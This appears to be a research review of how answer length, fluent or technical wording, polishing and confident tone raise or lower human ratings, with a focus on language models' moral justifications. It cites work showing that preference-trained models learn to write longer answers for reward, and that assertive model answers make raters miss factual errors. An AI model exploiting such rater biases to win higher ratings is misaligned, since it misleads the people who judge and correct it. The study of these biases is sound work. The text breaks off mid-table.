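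Treating a mediator as a confounder can do harm in training as well as in measurement. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes the problem for a common method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A long answer might score 0.1 above the group's average for quality. If the developers add a bonus for short answers that averages 0.2 across the group, and the long answer gets none of it, its total reward will be 0.1 below average. Training will then discourage that answer, even if it was long because it covered something the others missed.

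### What sixty more words can do

A teacher asks whether it would be wrong to add three marks to a struggling student's exam so that she wins a scholarship awarded for the highest mark. A short answer gives one reason in 25 words: "It would be wrong to raise her mark. A mark should show how well a student did in the exam, and this one would not." Each addition below is 60 words long.

| Addition | Text |
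|---|---|
| An overlooked person | There is also the student who would otherwise win the scholarship. That student earned the higher mark and would lose the money because of you, and may not be able to afford university without it. He or she does not know that you are considering this, so cannot object, and would never find out why somebody else had won instead. |
| The same reason again | The purpose of an exam mark is to show how well someone performed in that exam. If you added marks for answers that she did not give, her mark would no longer serve this purpose. It would show a better performance than the one she actually gave, and a mark that does this is not doing what marks are for. |

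Both additions bring the answer to 85 words. The one about the other student gives the teacher something new to consider, because the favor no longer looks like a harmless kindness that conflicts only with an abstract rule. The repetitive one adds nothing to consider. A correction that deducts a fixed amount for 60 extra words would treat the two answers alike, though only the repetitive one deserves the deduction. Cutting both back to 25 words would remove nothing of substance from the repetitive answer, but the other answer would have to drop one of its considerations or state them all much more briefly.

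Even the useful addition is longer than it needs to be. "It would also take the scholarship from the student who earned it" introduces the same person in 12 words. The other 48 are partly detail, such as the risk to the student's place at university, and partly padding. So length can be both a mediator and a confounder within a single answer, and we can tell from the word count only that the fair deduction lies somewhere between nothing and the full amount.

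Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) drew a similar contrast in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using general instructions instead of moral dilemmas, with GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers beat GPT-4's ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an ordinary answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did badly. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects ratings mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

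This supports the idea that length affects ratings through the reasons an answer gives, at least for one judge and for crude padding. A judge can easily notice that an answer appears three times, but the repetitive addition about the exam puts an old reason into new words, which may be harder to notice. Hu and colleagues also measured information by conditional entropy, a statistical property of the text that cannot establish whether the details in a longer answer were relevant to the question.

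### Clear prose and empty caveats

A bad argument can be easy to read. The teacher might get the answer "It's fine to raise her mark, because she needs the money and nobody will ever find out." Because this is clear, a careful reader can see at once that secrecy doesn't make the act right, but a less careful reader may find that it makes sense and not examine it further.

In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that people often stop investigating a question once the answer feels clear. We can't investigate every question to the end, so we treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that we have thought enough. But that feeling is different from understanding, and someone who wants to mislead us can produce it deliberately. They have an advantage over an honest writer, who also has to be accurate. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and his main examples are conspiracy theories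 and bureaucratic scores, so it is only a possible account of how people read moral justifications.

Many of the debate posts were reasonably clear but poorly reasoned. The correlation between the experts' scores for clarity and cogency was only 0.41. By majority score, 150 of the 304 posts got the lowest mark for cogency but just 42 got the lowest mark for clarity, so at least 108 posts with the lowest mark for cogency scored higher for clarity. A rater who judged the reasoning by the clarity of the writing would have overrated many of them.

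Caveats need the same scrutiny. "Unless you made a mistake when you first added up her marks" is a real exception to the verdict on the teacher, because correcting an error would make the mark more accurate. "Although every school is different" sounds just as careful but doesn't identify a case where the verdict would change. A rater who gives both caveats the same credit is rewarding the appearance of caution. Such a rater might be easy to impress, since people arguing online seldom address objections. Only one of the 304 posts got the top majority score for rebutting the counterarguments a reader could anticipate, and 231 got the lowest.

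A judge that rewards a feature without checking it can still score well if that feature usually accompanies the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found this in models that judge answers to questions about images and tend to prefer the more informative answer. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the models judged correctly more than 65% of the time. Always choosing the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68%. When the researchers balanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the models' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

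A rater who likes every caveat could likewise seem discerning if most of the caveats were relevant. To find out whether the rater had checked them, researchers would have to compare the rater's scores for answers that differ only in whether the caveat applies to the case.

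## Whether longer answers are rated higher when the content is the same

People who rated the repetitive answer about the scholarship exam above the short one would be showing a length bias, but those who preferred the answer that mentions the other student might just be recognizing a better answer. Most research on human raters can't separate these cases because it has compared texts that differ in both length and content. A few experiments come closer to separating them because the researchers lengthened the texts themselves.

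### Essay grades and word counts

In 2005 the SAT, an American college admissions test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the lengths and grades of sample essays from the test's maker, the College Board. Essays of about 100 words typically got the lowest grade, one, and essays of about 400 words got the highest, six, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Obfuscate your way to the top*. Perelman claimed that someone who graded by length alone would be right over 90% of the time. He told Connecticut Public (2005) that he had realized he could score the ungraded samples before reading them.

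Perelman had only a few dozen essays, which the College Board used to train graders and prepare students. Essays chosen to illustrate each grade probably show a clearer link between length and score than ordinary essays do, but the link also appears in larger collections. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, cite an estimate that word count explains 39% of the variance in SAT essay scores, a correlation of about 0.62. They also cite a review in which most studies of written answers found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70.

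The correlation between length and score weakens when students have more time. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, combined College Board reports with data from his own tests. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variance in scores for 25-minute essays, about 20% for one-hour essays, and 10% or less when students had 72 hours. For untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%.

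Graders may therefore care less about length when every student has had time to write a full answer. But lengths also tend to vary less when students have a word limit, so length can explain less of the difference in grades even if graders value it as much as before.

The human texts in moral comparisons are often like the 25-minute essay, in that someone writes a few sentences about a question they may never have considered. Length may then be a fair sign of how much the writer had to say, but it is a poorer sign for a language model, which can write 400 words as easily as 100. Raters who associate length with effort in human writing could therefore overrate a model's long answers.

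### Trained graders and student teachers

Fleckenstein and colleagues examined whether graders reward length for its own sake. They analyzed 2,389 English essays by upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to discuss whether relating well to students matters more in a teacher than excellent knowledge of the subject. Trained raters scored each essay from 0 to 5. The researchers also had a measure of each student's English, based on school grades, reading and listening tests, and how good the students thought they were at writing in English.

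Students with better English wrote somewhat longer essays (a correlation of 0.36). English proficiency and background factors such as gender explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. The extra 24 percentage points could reflect a length bias or better arguments in the longer essays. A student can have good English and little to say about teachers, and the researchers did not measure the essays' ideas separately.

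For a second study, they recruited 84 student teachers and gave each nine essays from the same collection. The essays were short (up to 261 words), medium or long (at least 319 words), and each length group had equal numbers of essays that the trained raters had scored 2, 3 and 4. The student teachers used the same scoring guide.

| Trained raters' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
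|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The student teachers gave short essays higher scores (3.11 on average) than long ones (2.70), and the difference was largest for the weakest essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many teachers of English as a foreign language see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a longer essay usually contains more of them.

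The student teachers' lower marks for long essays show a bias against length only if the trained raters' scores were fair. If those raters gave extra credit for length, a long essay they scored 2 would be worse than a short essay they scored 2, and the student teachers would have been right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained raters, and conclude that the professionals' preference for longer essays is at least partly justified. But they also cite two earlier comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' did, so experience may teach raters to value length whether or not they should.

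### Length in preference data

Length became a concern once developers began training language models on people's choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts and trained models on those choices (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The models learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers controlled for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, down about five percentage points. Length also explained about a third of the gap between that model and one of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

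Stiennon and colleagues treat length as a confounder, but they point out that the best length depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity. In separate ratings, their models improved most on coverage, or how much of a post's important information a summary included. Some of the five points may therefore reflect a real improvement that slightly longer summaries made possible.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) dealt with length by asking raters to imagine that each summary had a word budget equal to its actual length, and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. The instruction may be the reason, but the paper doesn't report a group that rated the same summaries without it.

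Training a model on people's slight preference for longer answers can make its answers much longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three sets of preference data, one of which recorded people's choices between answers to general questions. In all three, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but training on the choices about general questions raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained for general questions, compared with 53% for technical questions, where the preferences came from users' votes.

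They also trained models only to produce answers close to a target length. These models beat the originals about as often as models trained on preference data did (56% versus 58% on the general questions). But the answers were judged by language models simulating human raters, so we can't infer from this result how much people like longer answers.

More recent studies have used raters with relevant expertise. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers between answers to scientific questions. They estimated the effects of length and of unique content (material that the other answer didn't cover), accounting for citations. An answer with more unique content was more likely to be chosen, by 4.2 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. The effect of length was −1.2 points, which was not statistically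 significant.

This suggests that experts reward what a longer answer adds, but Hou and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller dataset. Among 169 choices by 31 annotators with or working toward PhDs, a typical difference in length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points, and unique content had no significant effect. All 169 pairs came from the same two models, so if one of them usually wrote both longer and better answers, an effect of quality would look like an effect of length. The larger dataset is better evidence because it covers 23 models. In both datasets, though, a program estimated unique content from overlap in meaning, without checking whether the extra material was relevant or correct.

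*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians also systematically preferred longer answers. The study used 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by at least 736 clinicians, who did not know which models had written them. Long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% and 24%), though the long answers may have been for harder cases.

Elhassan and colleagues then tried to predict 5,168 of the choices from different features of the answers. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness gave a fit of 0.551, where 0 is no better than guessing. A group of "surface" features did slightly better, at 0.588, but it combined length with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness. Completeness depends largely on content, since leaving out a necessary test makes an answer worse. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups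 must largely have predicted the same choices. These figures therefore don't show how much length contributed by itself.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 Americans recruited online either read or listen to the same pairs of chatbot answers and rate each answer from 1 to 100. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the same increase in length went with a rise of 4.92 points among readers and 3.52 among listeners.

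Both groups received the same content, so any real difference between them must come from whether they read or heard it. Readers can see at once that an answer is long, which may make it look thorough, while listeners have to sit through it. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). The longer answers may also have been better, so both groups may have been partly right to prefer them.

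### Reversing the lengths of legal answers

In the *JudgmentBench* study, the intended better answer was almost always the longer one, but the lawyers picked it only about two-thirds of the time, so they were not choosing by length alone.

Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth and completeness, which usually take more words. The typical excellent answer was about twice as long as the intermediate one, so quality and length were hard to separate. But the lawyers picked the better answer only slightly more often when the difference in length was larger, in 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of those with the largest (at least 962 words). If length influenced them, they may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

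Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new intermediate answer would have about 1,500. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments about pairs they had already compared in the original study.

| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent answer chosen before | Excellent answer chosen after |
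|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answers went from winning most comparisons to losing most of them. The drop of 26.7 percentage points is large, but with only 12 lawyers, the 95% confidence interval is wide (11.3 to 41.1 points).

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to divide the excellent answers' original advantage into a part associated with length, *L*, and a remaining part, *Q*:

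P(excellent chosen before) = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

P(excellent chosen after) = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Under this model, being longer helped the excellent answers exactly as much as being shorter later hurt them, and nothing else changed. *L* is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for *Q*. On these assumptions, the excellent answers would win 57% of the time if the lengths were balanced, and length accounts for about 66% of their original advantage.

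As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it is doubtful that only the length changed. An intermediate answer that grows from 500 words to 1,500 can cover issues that the original left out.

The estimate is sensitive to this. If the extra space let the weaker answers fully match the excellent ones in substance, so that *Q* fell to zero in the second round, *L* would be 6.3 points, and length would account for about 31% of the original advantage instead of 66%. *L* could be smaller still if the weaker answers became better than the excellent ones, and it would be larger than 13.3 points if the extra words were mostly padding that made the weaker answers worse. The follow-up therefore tested longer answers with an unknown amount of added content. It gives good evidence that lawyers' choices change when answers get longer, but not that length alone causes the change.

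### Adding words without adding content

The clearest evidence that people reward padding comes from academic peer review. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) examined how people rated reviews of ten papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers lengthened one review of each paper from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and copied in the paper's abstract.

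They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed for the conference, or overseen its reviewers, to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The raters had the paper itself but had not seen its reviews before, and they did not know the experiment was about length. On a scale from 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. If we pick one rating of each version of the same review at random and split ties evenly, the padded version has a 64% chance of scoring higher.

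The raters also scored four specific qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised all four scores, but it raised coverage, or whether the review dealt with everything it should, by far the most (0.83 points). It raised the score for understanding of the paper by only 0.25 points. The raters seem to have taken the amount of text as a sign of how much the review covered, and this affected their overall view.

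Some of the padding added information. A summary with the abstract pasted into it describes the paper more fully, and a rater might fairly credit it for that. But the raters could read the same abstract in the paper, and the padding did not improve the reviewer's criticisms, so the experiment comes close to measuring a pure length bias, at least for experts who rate one text at a time. A rater who saw both versions side by side, as in a comparative moral Turing test, might notice that the longer one merely repeated the shorter one and mark it down.

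Extra wording had a weaker effect in a study where people compared two versions directly. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), people listened to pairs of spoken clips with the same meaning, one concise and one more richly worded. Their average preference for the richer clip was 54.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. Richer wording changes more than length, so some listeners may have liked the variety. The effect may be smaller because people compared the clips directly, because the clips were spoken, or because the change was less drastic than tripling the length of a review.

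### What this implies for moral justifications

None of these researchers varied length alone in moral texts. The essays about teachers are closest in subject because students argued about what matters more in a teacher, but the raters assessed their English writing as well as their arguments. Broukhim and colleagues deliberately left out the conversations in their source that were meant to be controversial. We therefore have to infer how length affects moral ratings from other kinds of text, where its effect ranges from clearly raising ratings to possibly lowering them.

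The size of the difference in length also matters. Goldberg and colleagues nearly tripled the length of the reviews, whereas GPT-4's justifications in Aharoni's moral Turing test were only a quarter longer than the students'. If each doubling of length gives a text the same advantage in the Bradley–Terry model, the padded reviews' 64% would shrink to about 53% for a text that is a quarter longer. That lead is less than half the one implied by the 57% estimated for GPT-4, so length would explain some but not most of GPT-4's advantage. This is only a rough guide, because the texts and rating methods were so different. Even a small difference in length could have a larger effect if raters respond mainly to which text is longer, as the lawyers may have done.

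Padding raised the reviews' coverage scores more than their other scores, so it could affect ratings of whether a justification identifies everything morally relevant more than ratings of whether its conclusion follows from its reasons. Kilov and colleagues asked raters about these two abilities separately, and a similar questionnaire could test this.

Researchers could turn the three answers to the teacher into an experiment by writing similar sets for many other dilemmas and having each rater score only one answer from a set. If raters scored the repetitive 85-word answer higher than the 25-word one, the difference would show the effect of length, because both give the same reason. If they scored the answer about the other student higher than the repetitive one, the difference would show the effect of a new consideration at equal length. Other people could then compare the answers in pairs,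 to test whether the repetitive one loses any advantage once a rater can see that it adds nothing.

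## Whether fluent and technical wording raises ratings

Two answers can give the same reasons at the same length but in very different wording. One adviser might tell the teacher that raising the mark would be unfair to the student who earned the scholarship. Another might write that it would contravene distributive equity with respect to the meritorious candidate. The first answer is easier to read, while the second sounds more learned. In experiments, each quality has raised ratings, but under different conditions.

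### Needlessly long words

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Readers notice that a text feels easy or hard to read, but not always why, and they may take the feeling as a sign of something else. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites earlier experiments in which greater fluency led people to judge statements truer and to like things more.

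Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% told Oppenheimer they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He tested whether this works in five experiments with 27 to 85 students each.

For the first, he took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programs in English. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and made a milder version by replacing every third one. Each student read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. Together, these gave a score from −7 to +7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1.

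A thesaurus can supply a word that doesn't quite fit, so the altered excerpts may have been worse writing. Oppenheimer therefore had other students read one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated the author more intelligent, whether they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) or not (4.7 against 4.0). He also replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and the author's rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80, so mechanically replacing words can also raise ratings.

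The last two experiments changed only the print and kept the words identical, so differences in reasoning can't explain their results. A hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. But when the page obviously came from a printer low on toner, students rated the author higher than they did with a normal page (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer thinks they blamed the printer for the difficulty and overcorrected.

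The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports *p*-values below 0.05 for the effect of complexity in the first two experiments, but the test values it gives correspond to *p*-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test. Still, all the experiments in which the difficulty had no obvious cause found effects in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

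Oppenheimer's students judged authors and applicants rather than arguments. He warns that his results concern needless complexity. A long word may be the best choice when it is more precise, and experts may find their own field's jargon easy to read.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Technical material can also make a text more appealing. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to the 48 experts (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*).

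One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The added sentence traced the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. This doesn't explain why people make the mistake, but a reader could take it for the missing cause.

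The neuroscience also made the explanations longer. To separate the effects of neuroscience and length, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) padded some explanations that didn't mention the brain and shortened some that did. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, and the two effects were independent. Quality had a larger effect than either, as good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13.

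Mentions of the brain still swayed people who saw a good and a bad explanation side by side. They could choose either explanation or call the two equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, and 51.7% of the time when only the bad one did.

In another experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that used technical terms such as "parietal lobe" with explanations that referred plainly to the brain. Readers rated both kinds higher than explanations without neuroscience, and the technical terms had no additional effect. Readers seem to have liked the idea that the brain was involved, even when it was expressed in plain words.

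Adding neuroscience to an explanation has a modest effect on its ratings, and the effect depends on the audience. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own classroom experiment, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience barely changed the average rating of the bad explanation (from −0.04 to 0.07) and lowered that of the good one (from 0.83 to 0.28). In a separate online study of 430 people, it raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise.

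### Why jargon helps some texts and harms others

Oppenheimer replaced words in texts that already had substance, whereas Weisberg's team added material to explanations that often gave no reason. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo varied both the method of changing the wording and the completeness of the explanation. About 730 participants for each level of completeness rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was.

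One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing it can produce light. The researchers either added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves or replaced ordinary words with it without changing the length. The complete explanation gave each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the visible light.

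| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replaces words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replaces words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The figures are changes in rating compared with the same explanation without jargon. All are statistically significant except −0.10, −0.02 and −0.08. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when it made them harder to understand. It made fuller explanations harder to understand without making them more satisfying.

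Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In later experiments, people reported fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from them. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, without making them more satisfying. An impression of expertise therefore can't fully account for why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying.

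After readers had to explain the phenomenon themselves, their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if the explanations contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they didn't. Defining the terms is apparently a less reliable remedy, at least for ease of reading. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, an experiment with 650 people, found that jargon made scientific information harder to process even when the text defined it.

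A moral justification can have the same kind of gap. "It would be wrong to raise her mark because you shouldn't do it" is plainly circular. "It would be wrong to raise her mark because it would violate procedural justice" may satisfy a reader who couldn't say what procedural justice requires, though it may give a real reason to someone who knows the term. If the answer already describes the student who would lose the scholarship if her mark were raised, adding the phrase should make the answer little more satisfying and may make it harder to follow.

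This is an inference from explanations of science, and the effect may be weaker in ethics because most people have some idea of what "rights" and "fairness" mean, but few know scientific terms like "lepton". People may also be less willing to assume that an expert could fill in a missing moral reason than a missing scientific one.

### Errors and polished text

Spelling and grammar errors may lower ratings by slowing the reader down or by making the writer seem careless even when the meaning is obvious, as with "freind". The student teachers in Fleckenstein's study may have marked long essays down for their errors, but those essays also differed in content. Measuring the effect of errors alone requires graders to score the same argument with and without them. Researchers have also added typos to models' moral answers.

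Language models can now correct a text's errors and improve its flow at the same time. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. A model then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

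Readers found the assisted paragraphs clearer (by 9.5 points out of 100) and much more informative (by 23.4 points). They were also far more likely to think the writers had a higher level of education. But these figures combine polishing with writing from scratch. Some models had received the writer's full paragraph, while others had only a list of reasons, or only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed, so that the model had to supply the reasons itself.

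The better test of presentation is the group in which the model had the full paragraph and was told not to change its length. Across 20 qualities, including clarity, confidence and various emotions, readers' ratings shifted by an average of 6.0 points when the model was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it, compared with 10.5 when it had only the number. Rewording alone therefore seems to change readers' impressions considerably, but these averages count shifts in either direction, so they don't show how much clearer or better argued the polished paragraphs seemed.

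Röttger and colleagues also tested persuasion, with 7,996 new readers. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, and was not significant when it had changed that impression little. This fits the idea that a better impression of the writer makes a text more persuasive. However, the AI changed impressions most when it was given the least material, so the more persuasive paragraphs may also have contained more of the AI's own reasons.

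Even light polishing can affect content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language (2026)* found that models significantly altered the meaning of essays when asked to correct only the grammar. *CLEAR (2025)*, a study of how models rewrite arguments, found less change in meaning when the researchers checked the texts by hand. But the models merged sentences, left some weak points in place and used fewer premises on average. A polished argument could therefore get a higher rating because of better wording, a clearer selection of reasons or a change in what it claims.

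Studies of advice have a further problem, because people often use a model to write more as well as to write better. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answer 15 health questions, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians who didn't know which answers were assisted rated those answers higher on every measure, from accuracy to empathy. But the assisted answers averaged about 120 words and the others 75, and most of the health workers had simply typed the patient's question into ChatGPT. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of wording, length and medical content.

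The study is more informative about ease of reading. The assisted answers required about 13.4 years of schooling, against 11.8 for the unassisted ones, according to a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. Yet when eight women who were not clinicians compared pairs of answers, they found the assisted one easier to understand 57.6% of the time. The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is well organized or explains its advice, which may have mattered more to the women than long words did.

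### The wording of model justifications

Models' moral justifications appear to combine educated vocabulary with prose that is easy to read, although the evidence that they are easy to read is indirect. GPT-4's answers in Aharoni's experiment used phrases such as "personal autonomy", and GPT-4o used more moral language than Appiah, but neither study measured how easily people read the answers. The closest evidence comes from the political paragraphs and the health advice, where readers found the assisted text clearer or easier even though it sounded more educated or used longer words and sentences.

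This combination may avoid the penalty that Oppenheimer found, in which needlessly long words made authors seem less intelligent. He used a thesaurus to replace ordinary words with longer ones whether or not they fitted, while a model can choose a formal phrase that suits the sentence and most readers know. His results also make it unlikely that long words alone gave GPT-4 its large lead on intelligence.

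Better wording probably matters more when the human writers are weaker. In Röttger's study, assistance made writers who had seemed unconfident come across as 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. Some of this difference could be regression to the mean, since some paragraphs will have scored low by chance. If clarity follows the same pattern, wording would explain more of GPT-4's advantage over first-year students than of GPT-4o's advantage over a professional columnist such as Appiah.

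Cruz and Lombrozo's method suggests a way to test whether moral vocabulary hides gaps in the reasoning. Raters could score a justification, explain in their own words why the act is wrong, and score the justification again. If phrases such as "personal autonomy" had only seemed to supply a reason, the second score should be lower. The score should fall less if the raters could say whose autonomy was at stake and how the act violated it.

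## Whether caveats and a confident tone raise or lower ratings

Two of the answers about the broken promise, "I think it would probably be wrong to cancel" and "It would, without any question, be wrong to cancel," differ only in how sure the writer sounds. Much of the evidence on which tone raters prefer comes from questions with a correct answer, such as whether a stock will rise. On those questions, people tend to favor confident sources until they learn that the sources have made mistakes. People who rate moral answers seldom get that kind of feedback, and they may also interpret confidence differently.

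### Confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students would rather have hired that adviser, although both predicted the same number of the 24 stocks correctly.

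The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and had been right more often. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for treating confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. The heuristic has some basis, because people who know more are often more confident, but it fails when someone sounds surer than they should.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confidence can also lower a witness's credibility, because errors do more damage when the witness was confident about them. As the British Psychological Society describes the experiment, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.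 The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and still wrong. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses and concluded that credibility depends on whether a source's confidence was justified.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether these results differ because of whether people can find out how accurate an adviser is. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who suggested answers with high or low confidence and was either right or wrong about all five photographs. After each photograph, some participants learned how close the adviser had come, while others got no feedback. All participants then rated the adviser's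 credibility out of 5.

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, confidence raised the ratings by about a third of a point, whether or not the adviser was right. With feedback, it lowered the ratings of advisers who were wrong by more than half a point and made no significant difference for those who were right.

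A third group could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to get feedback. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. A confident tone can therefore make people less likely to check a source, which matters for any rating that depends on the rater noticing a flaw.

Some people do seem to distrust high confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation looked very certain. Advisers could also seem more expert when they were surer of some predictions than others, even if their average confidence fell. Reflective people may expect an expert to know which questions are hard. But in one of Price and Stone's experiments, the students who most enjoyed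 thinking leaned more toward the overconfident adviser. The two studies measured different traits, so we can't assume that thoughtful raters always penalize overconfidence.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how a confident tone affects people who are looking for mistakes. They had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Paid online workers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

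| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to the workers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

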